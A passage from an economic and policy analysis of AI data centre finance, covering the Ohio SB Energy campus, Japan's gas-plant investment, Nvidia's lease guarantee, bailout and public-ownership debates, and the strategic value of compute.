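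The two countries split the cash from each investment equally until each has received a set amount, and after that the United States takes 90 per cent. The set amount covers interest on Japan's money and repayment over up to 20 years. If Japan had paid in the full $33.3 billion at 5 per cent interest, for example, the set amount for the first year would be about $3.3 billion, half of it interest and half repayment. The United States would receive the same amount, so the plant would need $6.7 billion of free cash that year to pay Japan in full. Even if it ran at full power all year, it would have to earn about $83 per megawatt-hour on top of fuel and running costs.

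Any shortfall carries over to later years, so Japan bears much of the risk that the electricity sells for less than expected. The United States contributes land, permits and political support but none of the $33.3 billion, yet it receives half the cash from the start. It would therefore gain from high electricity prices, although the Department of Energy has promoted the plant as a way to lower them.

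Japan can refuse to fund an investment, but it would then temporarily lose its claim to interest, and the President could raise tariffs on Japanese goods. The memorandum is not legally binding, and either government can end it by written notice.

So far Japan has committed only a small part of the money. In April 2026, JBIC signed a loan of about $630 million as part of a $1.885 billion package that includes private banks. JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in United States* (2026) describes this as the initial investment, which is less than 6 per cent of the announced sum. A Japanese state insurer covers the private banks' share. According to JBIC's *Interim Environmental Examination Report* (2026), it decided to fund the plant on condition that an environmental review would follow, before the documents for that review existed and before the developer had decided where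 to put the turbines.

### Nvidia's guarantee

No government guarantees OpenAI's lease. SB Energy said in its request for fast-track permitting (*FAST-41 Initiation Notice*) that it did not expect federal financing for the data centres themselves. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders wanted a company with stronger credit to back it. In late July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might guarantee roughly $250 billion of lease and construction debt for the whole campus (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). By August 14 the figure was below $120 billion, and three days later the companies agreed on a maximum of $105 billion (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*).

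Most of the reduction came from covering less of the campus. At the rate first reported, a guarantee for 4.25 of the 8 IT-GW would have been about $133 billion, so the smaller coverage accounts for about $117 billion of the $145 billion reduction. Nvidia's exposure could rise again if it takes up its option on the rest.

The terms also changed, as The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* reports from Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must first try to find a new tenant at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell the site. Nvidia covers any remaining shortfall, much as Meta would at Hyperion. OpenAI has promised to repay anything Nvidia pays out, but a claim on an insolvent company may be worth very little.

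After a default, Nvidia can also take over the lease, allow it to end, or wait for up to a year while covering the project's costs. The guarantee expires 20 years after each lease begins, or earlier if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating or ends a lease on its own terms. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a report of a broader guarantee, under which Nvidia would cover the losses if OpenAI scrapped the lease and no other tenant came forward. Under the terms in the filing, which is the better evidence, OpenAI can leave in some circumstances without Nvidia owing anything.

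In return, Nvidia becomes the only supplier of AI computing equipment for the guaranteed part of the site. People familiar with the deal say it expects to sell hundreds of billions of dollars of chips there. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. As with its promises to CoreWeave, a sharp fall in demand for AI could require Nvidia to make payments just as its chip sales were falling.

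The guarantee covers only finished buildings. Until a building is finished, SB Energy and its lenders bear the risk that a permit or power line arrives late. OpenAI will start paying rent only as completed capacity becomes available (OpenAI, 2026).

### Who could stop the project, and when

| Stage | Who could stop or delay it | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for the gas plants | The US President, Japan | Japan had made a first loan |
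| Land | The Department of Energy, private landowners | The department had agreed to a lease, and in May SB Energy had options on private land |
| Wetlands and streams | Army Corps of Engineers, Ohio Environmental Protection Agency | The Corps permit was late |
| Building the gas plants | Federal reviewers, Ohio regulators | Ohio was considering a first plant of 1.7 GW |
| Local tax terms | Pike County and other local bodies | The county had published a non-binding draft |
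| Construction | SB Energy's lenders | SB Energy planned to start the first 800 MW by the end of the year |
| Operation | OpenAI, by failing to pay | Opening due in 2028 |

The wetlands permit has already changed the project. SB Energy applied to build on more than 1,000 acres of private land and later cut this to under 500. The federal Permitting Council, which coordinates reviews of large projects, attributed the Corps' delay to a major change SB Energy made to avoid a cultural site. SB Energy gave other reasons for dropping the land, including keeping the development in one piece, according to *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026). The company still plans 10 GW and says this application does not cover every part of the campus.

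A landowner or a county could shrink the campus, delay it or make it more expensive, but probably could not stop all of it. The federal government comes closest to a veto over the full 10 GW, because it controls the federal land, the Corps permit and the investment in the gas plants. Its control over the first 800 MW is weaker, because that part will mainly use AEP's existing network. But the Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) placed the initial phase on 189 acres of the federal site. If that plan still holds, the department is that phase's landlord.

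These federal roles conflict. The administration aims to finish its environmental review of the gas plants in seven months, while the United States is due to receive half of the first cash the investment pays out. A quick approval might still be sound, but the government conducting the review has a financial interest in the result.

### What Washington, Ohio and Pike County want

The federal government mainly wants speed. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to open federal land to them. In the memorandum with Japan, the United States agreed to arrange land, water and power for the investments where feasible. Officials have kept promoting the Ohio project. Steffen (2026) reported in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* that Assistant Energy Secretary Tim Walsh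 promoted it in Cincinnati in October. The administration presents the campus as part of a race for AI leadership, so a two-year delay would count as a loss to it even if the site eventually made money.

Ohio's government is more divided. A state representative welcomed the plant and its jobs in an Ohio House of Representatives statement, *State Representative Newman Applauds Recent Announcement Regarding Japan's $33 Billion Investment* (2026), but the state's utility regulators had already made large data centres pay for power they reserve and do not use. In 2025, legislators voted to end a sales tax exemption for data centres, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the change. The state also has to weigh pollution. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026), the first 1.7 GW plant could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases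 a year in a county with the ninth-highest cancer rate in the state.

Pike County wants reliable revenue. Forster (2026) explained in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* that SB Energy would owe no property tax on the former enrichment site because the federal government owns the land. A location that suits the federal government can therefore cost local schools revenue. In a draft published in November, Pike County (2026) proposed to exempt every building from property tax for 15 years in return for fixed payments of $1.5 billion. The county would receive another $300 million as construction loans closed, and guaranteed local sales tax would add $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion. In August, OpenAI had spoken of "hundreds of millions" in state and local tax over the project's life.

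The county's total depends heavily on how much SB Energy builds. Only $120 million of the $1.5 billion is due even if no building operates. With five buildings instead of 17, the total would fall to about $526 million. The tax exemption may also be worth far more than the payments. By Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates, the buildings for a 10 GW campus, with their cooling and electrical systems, would cost about $110 billion. The annual payments of $92 million at full size are less than 0.1 per cent of that, whereas American property taxes on commercial buildings commonly exceed 1 per cent of the buildings' value. The comparison is rough, because Ohio would probably not tax all of that equipment as property.

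Many residents are unconvinced. About 100 people filled the room when the county commissioners presented the draft on November 24, and WKKJ described the evening as partly an airing of frustrations and complaints.

Most of the promised jobs are in construction. The Department of Energy forecast more than 10,000 construction jobs over four years and more than 2,000 permanent jobs. OpenAI later estimated 35,000 construction jobs over six years and about 2,500 permanent ones. The county expects the permanent jobs to pay an average of $110,000 a year, which would matter a great deal in a county of about 27,000 people. But at the campus's estimated cost, each permanent job would take $164 million of investment, and a government that mainly wanted employment could create jobs elsewhere for far less.

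### Moratoriums, taxes and electricity bills

By August 2026, more than 500 American jurisdictions had banned or restricted data centres, according to The Next Web. Many use a moratorium, a temporary stop on new permits while officials write rules. St Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a proposed site. The count is better evidence of how widely opposition has spread than of how much construction it has prevented, because it includes restrictions much milder than a ban and a developer can often move to the next county.

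Public opinion on data centres was already split before the largest projects of 2026. In a national poll that Heatmap published in 2025, 44 per cent of Americans said they would welcome one near their home. People in south-eastern Ohio, where developers proposed at least nine data centres in about a year, have raised concerns about water, power, generator fumes and the look of the countryside.

Electricity prices give people who live far from any data centre a reason to object to them. PJM, which runs the grid in Ohio and all or part of 12 other states, pays power plants in advance to be available. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the 2025–26 cost to existing and expected data centres. Much of the cost eventually reaches household bills.

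Some states have responded through taxes. In 2025, Minnesota ended a sales tax exemption on the electricity that large data centres use and introduced annual fees of $2 million to $5 million, depending on their electricity demand. It extended the exemption for their computer equipment. A tax on electricity raises money for as long as the site runs, even if the owner stops buying new machines. Even a $5 million annual fee is small compared with the cost of a large campus, so it is unlikely to drive one away.

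Under the federal Ratepayer Protection Pledge, companies promise to bring or buy their own power and to pay for new lines whether or not they use them. In Ohio, SB Energy has agreed to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission, and the campus is supposed to cut its demand or supply backup power in emergencies. These promises address costs that a utility can trace to one customer, but they do less about higher prices across a shared market. The campus's first 800 MW of demand may compete with households for existing power in 2028, before most of the new gas plants are ready.

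### A hard case: dependence without ownership

Suppose one state owns 5 per cent of a data centre operator, while another owns no shares but relies on the operator's site to run its hospitals and army. The first state's financial loss is limited to the value of its shares. At the valuation of up to $50 billion that SB Energy has reportedly sought, a 5 per cent stake would be worth up to $2.5 billion. The first state can also sell its shares or offset the loss with other investments.

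The second state's loss depends on how quickly it can move its services. If each day without them cost $100 million, a 25-day outage would cost as much as the shareholder's entire investment. If another site could take over within a day, the loss would be at most $100 million, and the shareholder would have more at stake. A state that relies heavily on a data centre therefore has a large stake in it only if it lacks a substitute.

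A state that depends on a data centre with no substitute has a larger stake in it than a state that owns shares in it, and a financial estimate would understate that stake. Patients may die during an outage, or an army may be unable to respond to an attack, and no later payment would undo either. The two states may also want different things from the operator. If a hospital system cannot switch to another provider, the shareholder state gains when the operator raises its prices, while the government that runs the hospitals has to pay them.

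A state that depends on a data centre has often chosen to do so and could often buy backup capacity, but equivalent compute may take years to build or be unavailable at any price in a crisis. Until the backup exists, the state is exposed to decisions it may have no authority to influence. A 5 per cent shareholding would rarely give it that authority. A contract that gave its hospitals priority during a shortage, or a second site that could take over their work, would protect it better.

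## Public guarantees and public ownership

OpenAI's lenders in Ohio wanted a guarantor with stronger credit, and Nvidia agreed to be one. A government could also guarantee such loans, probably at a lower interest rate, because investors consider its promises safer than those of almost any company. Opponents call this a bailout, a word they also use for several other kinds of public support, which put taxpayers' money at risk in different ways.

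### Five arrangements that people call a bailout

A guarantee is a promise, made before anything has gone wrong, to pay lenders if the borrower does not. A rescue is money that a government provides once a company is in trouble, whether or not the government promised anything beforehand. A subsidy lowers the cost of building, and a tax credit is a subsidy that reduces a company's tax bill. A long-term purchase contract commits the government to buy compute for years at a set price. An equity stake makes the government a part-owner of the company.

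Suppose a data centre company borrows $100 billion, demand for AI is lower than expected, and its sites turn out to be worth only $50 billion.

| Arrangement | What the public loses | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Up to $50 billion | The lenders, and the borrower through lower interest beforehand |
| Rescue | Whatever officials decide to pay | The lenders, and the shareholders if they keep their shares |
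| Subsidy or tax credit | Nothing more, but the money already paid is gone | The builder, which risked less of its own money |
| Purchase contract | The gap between the agreed price and the lower market price | The operator and its lenders |
| Equity stake | The fall in the value of its shares | Nobody, if the shares were a gift, or the company if the state paid for them |

The differences are just as large when a company succeeds, because a guarantor earns at most a fee, while a shareholder's gain has no upper limit. The US government backed a $535 million loan to the solar manufacturer Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011, and lent $465 million to the carmaker Tesla, which repaid it early. Taxpayers lost nearly all of the Solyndra money but received little more than interest from Tesla, even though its shares later rose.

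A government can make or lose money on a rescue, depending on the terms. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury made a profit on the shares it took in banks but lost about $11 billion on General Motors.

Raskin (2026), in *Comments from the Editors*, stretches the word "bailout" further, applying it to a bill before Congress that would weaken environmental reviews of data centres and other projects. So do Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, who see the bill as part of a White House plan to protect AI companies from economic reality. Faster permits are worth money to developers and may expose neighbours to noise or pollution, but they do not make taxpayers responsible for anyone's debts.

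### What a guarantee costs

The expected cost of a guarantee is the size of the debt multiplied by the chance of default and by the share of the money that lenders would lose. For example, if $100 billion of debt has a 20 per cent chance of default over ten years, and a default would lose half the money, the expected cost to the public is $100 billion × 0.2 × 0.5, or $10 billion.

If the guarantee lowers the interest rate by three percentage points, the borrower saves up to $3 billion a year, and less as it repays the debt or if the government charges a fee. Over ten years the saving could approach $30 billion, three times the guarantee's expected cost.

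Most of that apparent bargain comes from moving risk to taxpayers. An expected loss of $10 billion over ten years is about one percentage point of interest a year. Lenders charge the other two points largely because they will lose either nothing or $50 billion, and the $50 billion loss would probably come when their other investments were also doing badly. Under a guarantee, taxpayers would have to cover that loss in a bad year, when tax revenue was falling and unemployment was rising.

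Public guarantees, like Hyperion-style ones, could all fall due in the same slump. Ten public guarantees would have an expected cost of $100 billion but could require $500 billion in payments at once.

A government that counts only cash payments records no cost when it signs a guarantee, and the full cost only after a default. US federal budgets have used a better method since 1992, which requires agencies to estimate a guarantee's lifetime cost and record it at the start, so the $10 billion in the example should appear. But the estimate depends on how likely officials think a default is, which is hard to judge for an industry this young. If they assumed 5 per cent instead of 20, the recorded cost would fall to $2.5 billion. The method also discounts future payments at the government's own borrowing rate, which leaves out the extra return that private lenders demand for bearing the risk.

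An implicit guarantee, which exists only because lenders expect a rescue, does not appear in the budget. Before 2008, investors lent cheaply to the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac because they believed the government would not let them fail, although no law promised this. The government took over both companies in 2008 and eventually put about $190 billion into them. It later received more than that in dividends, which nobody could have counted on at the time of the takeover.

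### What OpenAI asked for in autumn 2025

The argument over public backing for AI data centres became prominent in the autumn of 2025. In a letter on October 27, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane, asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to work with Congress on extending a tax credit for chip factories (Lehane, 2025). The extended credit would also cover makers of grid equipment, AI server production and AI data centres. The credit is worth 35 per cent of the investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025).

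Lehane separately asked the government to use "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees to expand industrial base capacity" and help manufacturers compete with China. His examples were copper, aluminium, electrical steel, rare earths, the materials for chips, and grid components such as transformers and cables. He also proposed a national stockpile of raw materials and federal finance for transmission lines.

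On November 5, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told an interviewer that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" for financing data centre chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied, "Exactly." After a public outcry, she said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further the next day, writing that the company did "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that made bad decisions. The Decoder quoted him as saying that if OpenAI's bets were wrong, "The market, not the government, will deal with it". He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout the same day. He argued that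 the United States had at least five major frontier model developers and that others would replace any that failed.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was not reassured and wrote to Sacks and the head of the science office on November 18 to ask whether they had planned any explicit or implicit backstop (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She suspected that OpenAI was deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have no choice but to save it. Sacks had still not replied by late January, when Warren wrote to Altman with further questions (Warren, 2026).

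The October letter supports Altman's denial in one respect, because Lehane asked for loan guarantees for manufacturers, not for OpenAI's data centres. Friar had therefore gone beyond the company's written request. Warren also overstated that request in her November letter when she described the guarantees as possible support for OpenAI's own commercial data centres, since cheaper transformers would help OpenAI only indirectly. However, in her January letter she quotes an earlier submission, from March 2025, in which OpenAI sought "[t]ax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure, which is closer to what Friar described.

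The tax credit deserved more of the attention. On $100 billion of eligible spending, a 35 per cent credit would certainly cost the public $35 billion, while the guarantee in the example has an expected cost of $10 billion. For a one-gigawatt campus costing $41 billion, as estimated earlier, the credit would be worth about $14.4 billion if it covered the chips and about $4.6 billion if it covered only the buildings and power equipment. Warren asked OpenAI whether its request included chip purchases. Altman could therefore reject guarantees for data centres while his company sought a data-centre subsidy that might be worth considerably more.

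In criticising OpenAI's finances, Warren calculated a gap of up to $300 billion between the company's $1.4 trillion of spending commitments and its expected revenue through 2033, but she counted revenue only from 2028. Adding the $90 billion of revenue listed in her letter for 2026 and 2027 reduces the gap to about $210 billion. She also left out salaries and every other cost outside those commitments, which would widen the gap again.

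### A national reserve of compute

In the same November statement, Altman suggested that governments could instead build and own AI data centres, as a strategic reserve of computing power, and keep the profits. He also said that they might commit to buying large amounts of compute, and that cheaper public finance could make sense for that purpose.

These two versions divide the risk differently. If a government owns the site and demand disappoints, it is left with a building and ageing chips, while the contractors and chip makers have already been paid. If it signs a long contract for capacity at a private site, the owner gains a dependable tenant and can borrow against the contract. This would help a company such as OpenAI much as a guarantee would, even if it were not called one.

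The comparison with an oil reserve is also misleading. Oil keeps for decades underground, but AI chips lose much of their value in about five years whether or not anyone uses them. Based on the earlier figures, a one-gigawatt reserve would cost around $8.3 billion a year before electricity. A reserve makes more sense if public agencies and universities use it every day, as they would a public supercomputer, and the government can redirect it in an emergency.

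### From guarantees to shares

By the summer of 2026, the debate had moved from whether the public should bear the risks of AI companies to whether it should own part of them. OpenAI had been discussing the idea with the White House for more than a year. In April it published a proposal for a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI developers and companies that use AI, and could pay the returns to American households.

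In early June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take half of the large AI companies. Days later, Trump confirmed that his administration was considering public stakes and said that under such an arrangement "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". Deutscher (2026) reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that OpenAI would donate its shares, and that Trump thought he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported that Altman had meanwhile sought a private meeting with Sanders.

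Sanders published his bill on June 18. It would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the biggest AI companies, payable in stock, and put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). An independent commission would run the fund and could block company decisions that harmed the public. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, puts the fund's estimated value at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American about $1,000 a year from a 5 per cent dividend. For a half stake to be worth that much, the companies together must be worth $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about $1.8 trillion of that at the time, so most of the fund's value would have to come from much larger businesses such as Google.

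On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government a 5 per cent stake in the company. Deutscher (2026) calculated in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* that the stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion. That is about $125 for each American, or $6 a year at the payout rate in Sanders's plan. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress. Other developers were supposed to give similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would.

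No agreement appears to have followed by early December. Trump was still interested in stakes on November 1, when Kyrylenko (2026) argued against them in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*. The value of 5 per cent of OpenAI has also become less certain. In September the company wanted a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion but found too few willing investors. It is now seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would make the stake worth $62.5 billion. It has put off selling shares to the public until the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

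Private gifts have moved faster. Revell (2026) reported in *Trump Accounts explained* that Elon Musk and his company SpaceX, which also develops AI, will give two SpaceX shares to every active Trump Account, an investment account for children. The government puts $1,000 into the accounts of children born from 2025 to 2028. The Treasury Secretary said an Anthropic founder also plans a large gift, Reuters reported in *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says* (2026). A gift of shares lets families benefit from a company's growth without state ownership, but it depends on the donor's generosity and reaches only households with an account.

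### The case for public backing

The case for using public money rests on three claims: AI data centres benefit people who do not pay for them, private lenders ignore those benefits, and public backing changes what gets built. If any of these claims is false, taxpayers are paying for something they would have had anyway or something that is not worth the price.

Lehane cited OpenAI's own analysis that the first $1 trillion of AI investment could add more than 5 per cent to US GDP over three years. That would be roughly $1.5 trillion. But he also wrote that OpenAI's plans alone would need about 20 per cent of the country's existing workers in certain skilled trades, such as electricians and mechanics. Many of them would have to leave other projects, and the output lost there should be subtracted from the gain.

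Economic growth is a weak argument for public loan guarantees, because businesses that save money by using AI pay the AI company for the service, and that revenue can support an ordinary loan. The argument is stronger for benefits that no customer pays for, such as military advantage or scientific knowledge that spreads freely. These benefits may well be large, but they vary between data centres. A data centre that generates advertising videos contributes less to them than one that runs defence or medical research.

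Lenders ignore such benefits because they earn nothing from them, but this does not mean they lend too little overall. Lenders competed to finance Hyperion, and investment has kept growing quickly. When lenders charge a weaker company more, they are mostly pricing the chance that it will not repay, which is a real cost whoever bears it. The argument is stronger for the infrastructure around the data centre. Lehane reported waits of more than two years for critical equipment, and one Midwestern transmission line took 13 years to finish. A new line benefits many users who never pay its builder, so private investors have too little reason to build it.

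Public backing may also lead to little or no extra construction. If companies would have built $80 billion of the $100 billion in the example without help, the public's expected cost of $10 billion adds only $20 billion of construction, at 50 cents per extra dollar instead of 10 cents. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio suggests that a large project can find private backing, although Nvidia wanted exclusive chip sales in return. Cheaper loans also do not help a site open sooner if it is waiting for a grid connection.

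Supporters can answer that governments care about where and how companies build, as well as how much. A government could back only sites that meet strict security standards or reserve capacity for public services in an emergency. Lenders have little reason to demand either. This is probably the best argument for public support, but it only justifies paying for those features, which the government might be able to secure through a grant or a purchase contract without taking on the whole debt.

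### Moral hazard and companies too important to fail

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Lenders normally charge more for a campus without a signed tenant, or refuse to finance it. With a full guarantee, they would have little reason to check for one, and developers would build more empty halls. A government can limit the problem by guaranteeing only part of the debt. If it covered 80 per cent of losses, lenders in the earlier example would still lose $10 billion in a default, so they would have good reason to examine the borrower.

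That remedy is not available for an implicit guarantee, because there is no contract to put conditions in. Critics on the left and right expect such a guarantee to develop. The conservative columnist Horowitz (2026) warned in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that Washington was returning to the doctrine of "too big to fail". In *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, Feeley (2026) expects the government to end up bearing the risk of private loans to data centres. The comparison with Fannie Mae is only partly convincing. Congress created Fannie Mae to support home ownership, which gave investors a reason to expect help, and its collateral was houses, which last much longer than chips. The short life of chips makes losses on AI loans more likely without making the government more likely to cover them.

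Some public protection against bad AI loans may already exist through life insurance. Private equity firms that lend to AI projects often own life insurers, and Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, pointed out that state guaranty funds pay policyholders when a life insurer fails. These funds normally cap each payment and raise the money from other insurers, which can often deduct some of it from their state taxes. The public might therefore bear part of the cost of bad AI loans even if no official had decided to help an AI company. The funds protect policyholders, though, and the borrower would still be bankrupt.

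Market prices give little sign that lenders expect Washington to rescue every borrower. If lenders were sure of a rescue, they would not charge weaker borrowers so much more than Meta or Microsoft. They might still expect help in a crisis that hit the whole industry, but that expectation would be harder to detect in the price of one company's debt.

Sacks's argument about replacement companies is reasonable when a single developer fails for its own reasons. It is weaker if several developers depend on the same lenders and suppliers, or if hospitals and the armed forces cannot switch to another model quickly. Even then, the government could keep the data centres running without saving their shareholders, because a bankruptcy court can transfer a working site to new owners. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urged lawmakers to prepare now to resist demands for a rescue. A refusal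 will be more credible if officials have also planned how to keep essential services running in the meantime.

### When the regulator is also a shareholder

Public ownership answers one complaint about bailouts, because taxpayers share the profits as well as the losses. But it may make bailouts more likely. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objected that Sanders's plan would give the government a reason to make sure the companies never failed. The Decoder raised the same worry about OpenAI's much smaller offer. If a company failed, politicians would have to explain to voters why a public investment had become worthless, and they could postpone that by putting in more money.

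Owning a company also conflicts with regulating it. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that while OpenAI was discussing its 5 per cent offer, the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. A gift to the government that issues a company's permits can look like payment for them, even if neither side means it that way. Rivals might also fear worse treatment if they gave nothing. In the same week, the Commerce Department lifted export controls it had imposed on an Anthropic model, which shows how much a single federal decision can matter to these companies.

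The conflict grows with the size of the stake. Suppose a new safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10 per cent. A 5 per cent share of OpenAI would lose about $4.3 billion, which is small compared with a federal budget of around $7 trillion. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and each American's yearly payment would fall from about $1,000 to $900. Voters would notice that, and a regulator might hesitate to impose the rule.

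Those who favour a public share have several replies. The government already takes 21 per cent of companies' taxable profits, so it has long had a financial interest in businesses it regulates. However, a tax applies to all companies on the same terms and gives officials no vote at shareholder meetings. A fund could hold shares without votes or leave decisions to independent managers. Tom's Hardware likened OpenAI's proposal to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. Placing shares directly in people's accounts would keep the government further away from the company, although voters with AI shares might still object to rules that lowered the shares' value.

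Unlike a passive fund, the fund Sanders proposes would hold voting shares so that the public could stop harmful decisions from inside the company. This could strengthen oversight if the commission were willing to accept a smaller dividend when safety required it. Ordinary regulation can achieve the same control without the financial conflict of interest. A government also does not need ownership to have a veto. The US government can already block plant closures at U.S. Steel through a "golden share", which gives it special powers over certain decisions.

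The US government's recent investments show how hard it is to keep politics out of public ownership. Between January 2025 and the end of July 2026, the government announced 37 deals involving ownership, worth $27.6 billion, according to Hillman (2026) in *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*. One deal gave it about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel. Intel shareholders have sued, arguing that the government had no right to demand shares in return for grants made under the previous administration. In *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, Taylor-Kale (2026), a former assistant secretary of defence, welcomed the lawsuit because Congress had not challenged the deals itself.

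A company that gives shares to a friendly administration cannot choose who will control them after the next election. Later governments will inherit these shares and may want to use them for different purposes. Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressive Democrats are already considering how to use the stakes for their own goals.

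## Strategic value: why states care what is built and where

Investors price a data centre by the income they expect from it. Governments also care about its strategic value, meaning how much it contributes to a state's power and safety. Two data centres with the same market price can differ greatly in strategic value, depending on what runs inside them and which country they are in.

### Five values of the same campus

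The value of a data centre depends on who is assessing it. A buyer would pay the market price. Replacing a one-gigawatt campus would cost about $41 billion and take two years or more. For a thief, the value is in what he can copy or carry away, and for an enemy who destroys the site, it is in the harm done to the victim. For a state that relies on the data centre, the value is in what the state could no longer do if it lost the site.

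Two identical one-gigawatt campuses could have different uses. A social media company might use one to rank advertisements. The other might store and run a frontier model for businesses and government departments, while the model's developer uses the remaining chips for research.

| Kind of value | Advertising campus | Frontier model campus |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | Depends on advertising income | Depends on the developer's income |
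| Replacement cost | About $41 billion | About $41 billion |
| Worth to a thief | Personal data, ranking software | Model weights, research, users' data |
| Worth to an enemy who destroys it | Lost advertising income | Interrupted services, delayed research |
| Worth to a state that relies on it | Little, unless it needs the chips | Great, if no other site can take over |

A data centre campus that hosts a frontier AI model matters more to a foreign state than one used for advertising, because the state could steal the model or interrupt the services that depend on it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, names China and Russia as likely to attempt both. A spy service might also want the advertising campus's records of what millions of people read and buy. The advertising campus might well sell for more, because an established hyperscaler is a safer tenant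 than a young AI company.

If a developer keeps a second copy of a model's weights at another site, an enemy gains less by destroying the first copy, because the developer can restart the service wherever there are free chips. But the second copy also gives thieves another place to try to steal the weights.

The campuses differ mostly in their software. The owner of the advertising campus could load a frontier model onto the same machines within days, so a government short of compute in a crisis might value that campus highly too. American export law already distinguishes between the two uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule described below, exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, because they "do not pose the same national security threat".

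### The argument from national interest

The case for treating data centres as a national interest has three premises: compute largely determines how capable AI is, capable AI brings economic and military power, and the country where the compute is located controls it. If all three are true, a government should want large data centres on its own soil or that of close allies. If the third is false, a government gains much less from hosting a data centre that a foreign company runs from abroad.

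Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early version of the argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He forecast that the largest training cluster would draw about 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. He wanted the United States and its democratic allies to host these clusters because a dictatorship might steal the model weights or seize the site. His forecast for 2026 was about right. In March 2026, the largest cluster tracked by the research group Epoch AI drew an estimated 1 GW, according to *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy.

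### Compute and better algorithms

For more than a decade, developers have made models more capable partly by training them with more compute. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Egan (2025) says that the compute used to train notable models doubles roughly every five and a half months and that performance has improved predictably with it.

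Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given level of performance. Egan cites research in which the requirement halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates a gain of about six times a year. A country with a tenth of the leader's compute could match today's best model in about 27 months at the slower rate, or about 15 at the faster one, provided it learns the methods. The leader will have better models by then, but 15 months is a short lead if the model the rival can now build is dangerous.

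Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, strengthened this objection in December 2026 when he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Egan cites Epoch AI's estimate that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 6.4 × 10^26. If that estimate is right, some of the leading models of 2026 needed less than a sixth of the training compute of a leading model from the year before. Kaplan warned that outside estimates for Claude had typically been too high, and the estimate for Grok 4 may be too.

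A one-gigawatt campus of the kind now under construction could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in less than three days. This assumes that each of its 420,000 GPUs sustains 10^15 operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of the rated speed of Nvidia's current chips. At the same speed per GPU, a 30 MW site could finish the run in about three months.

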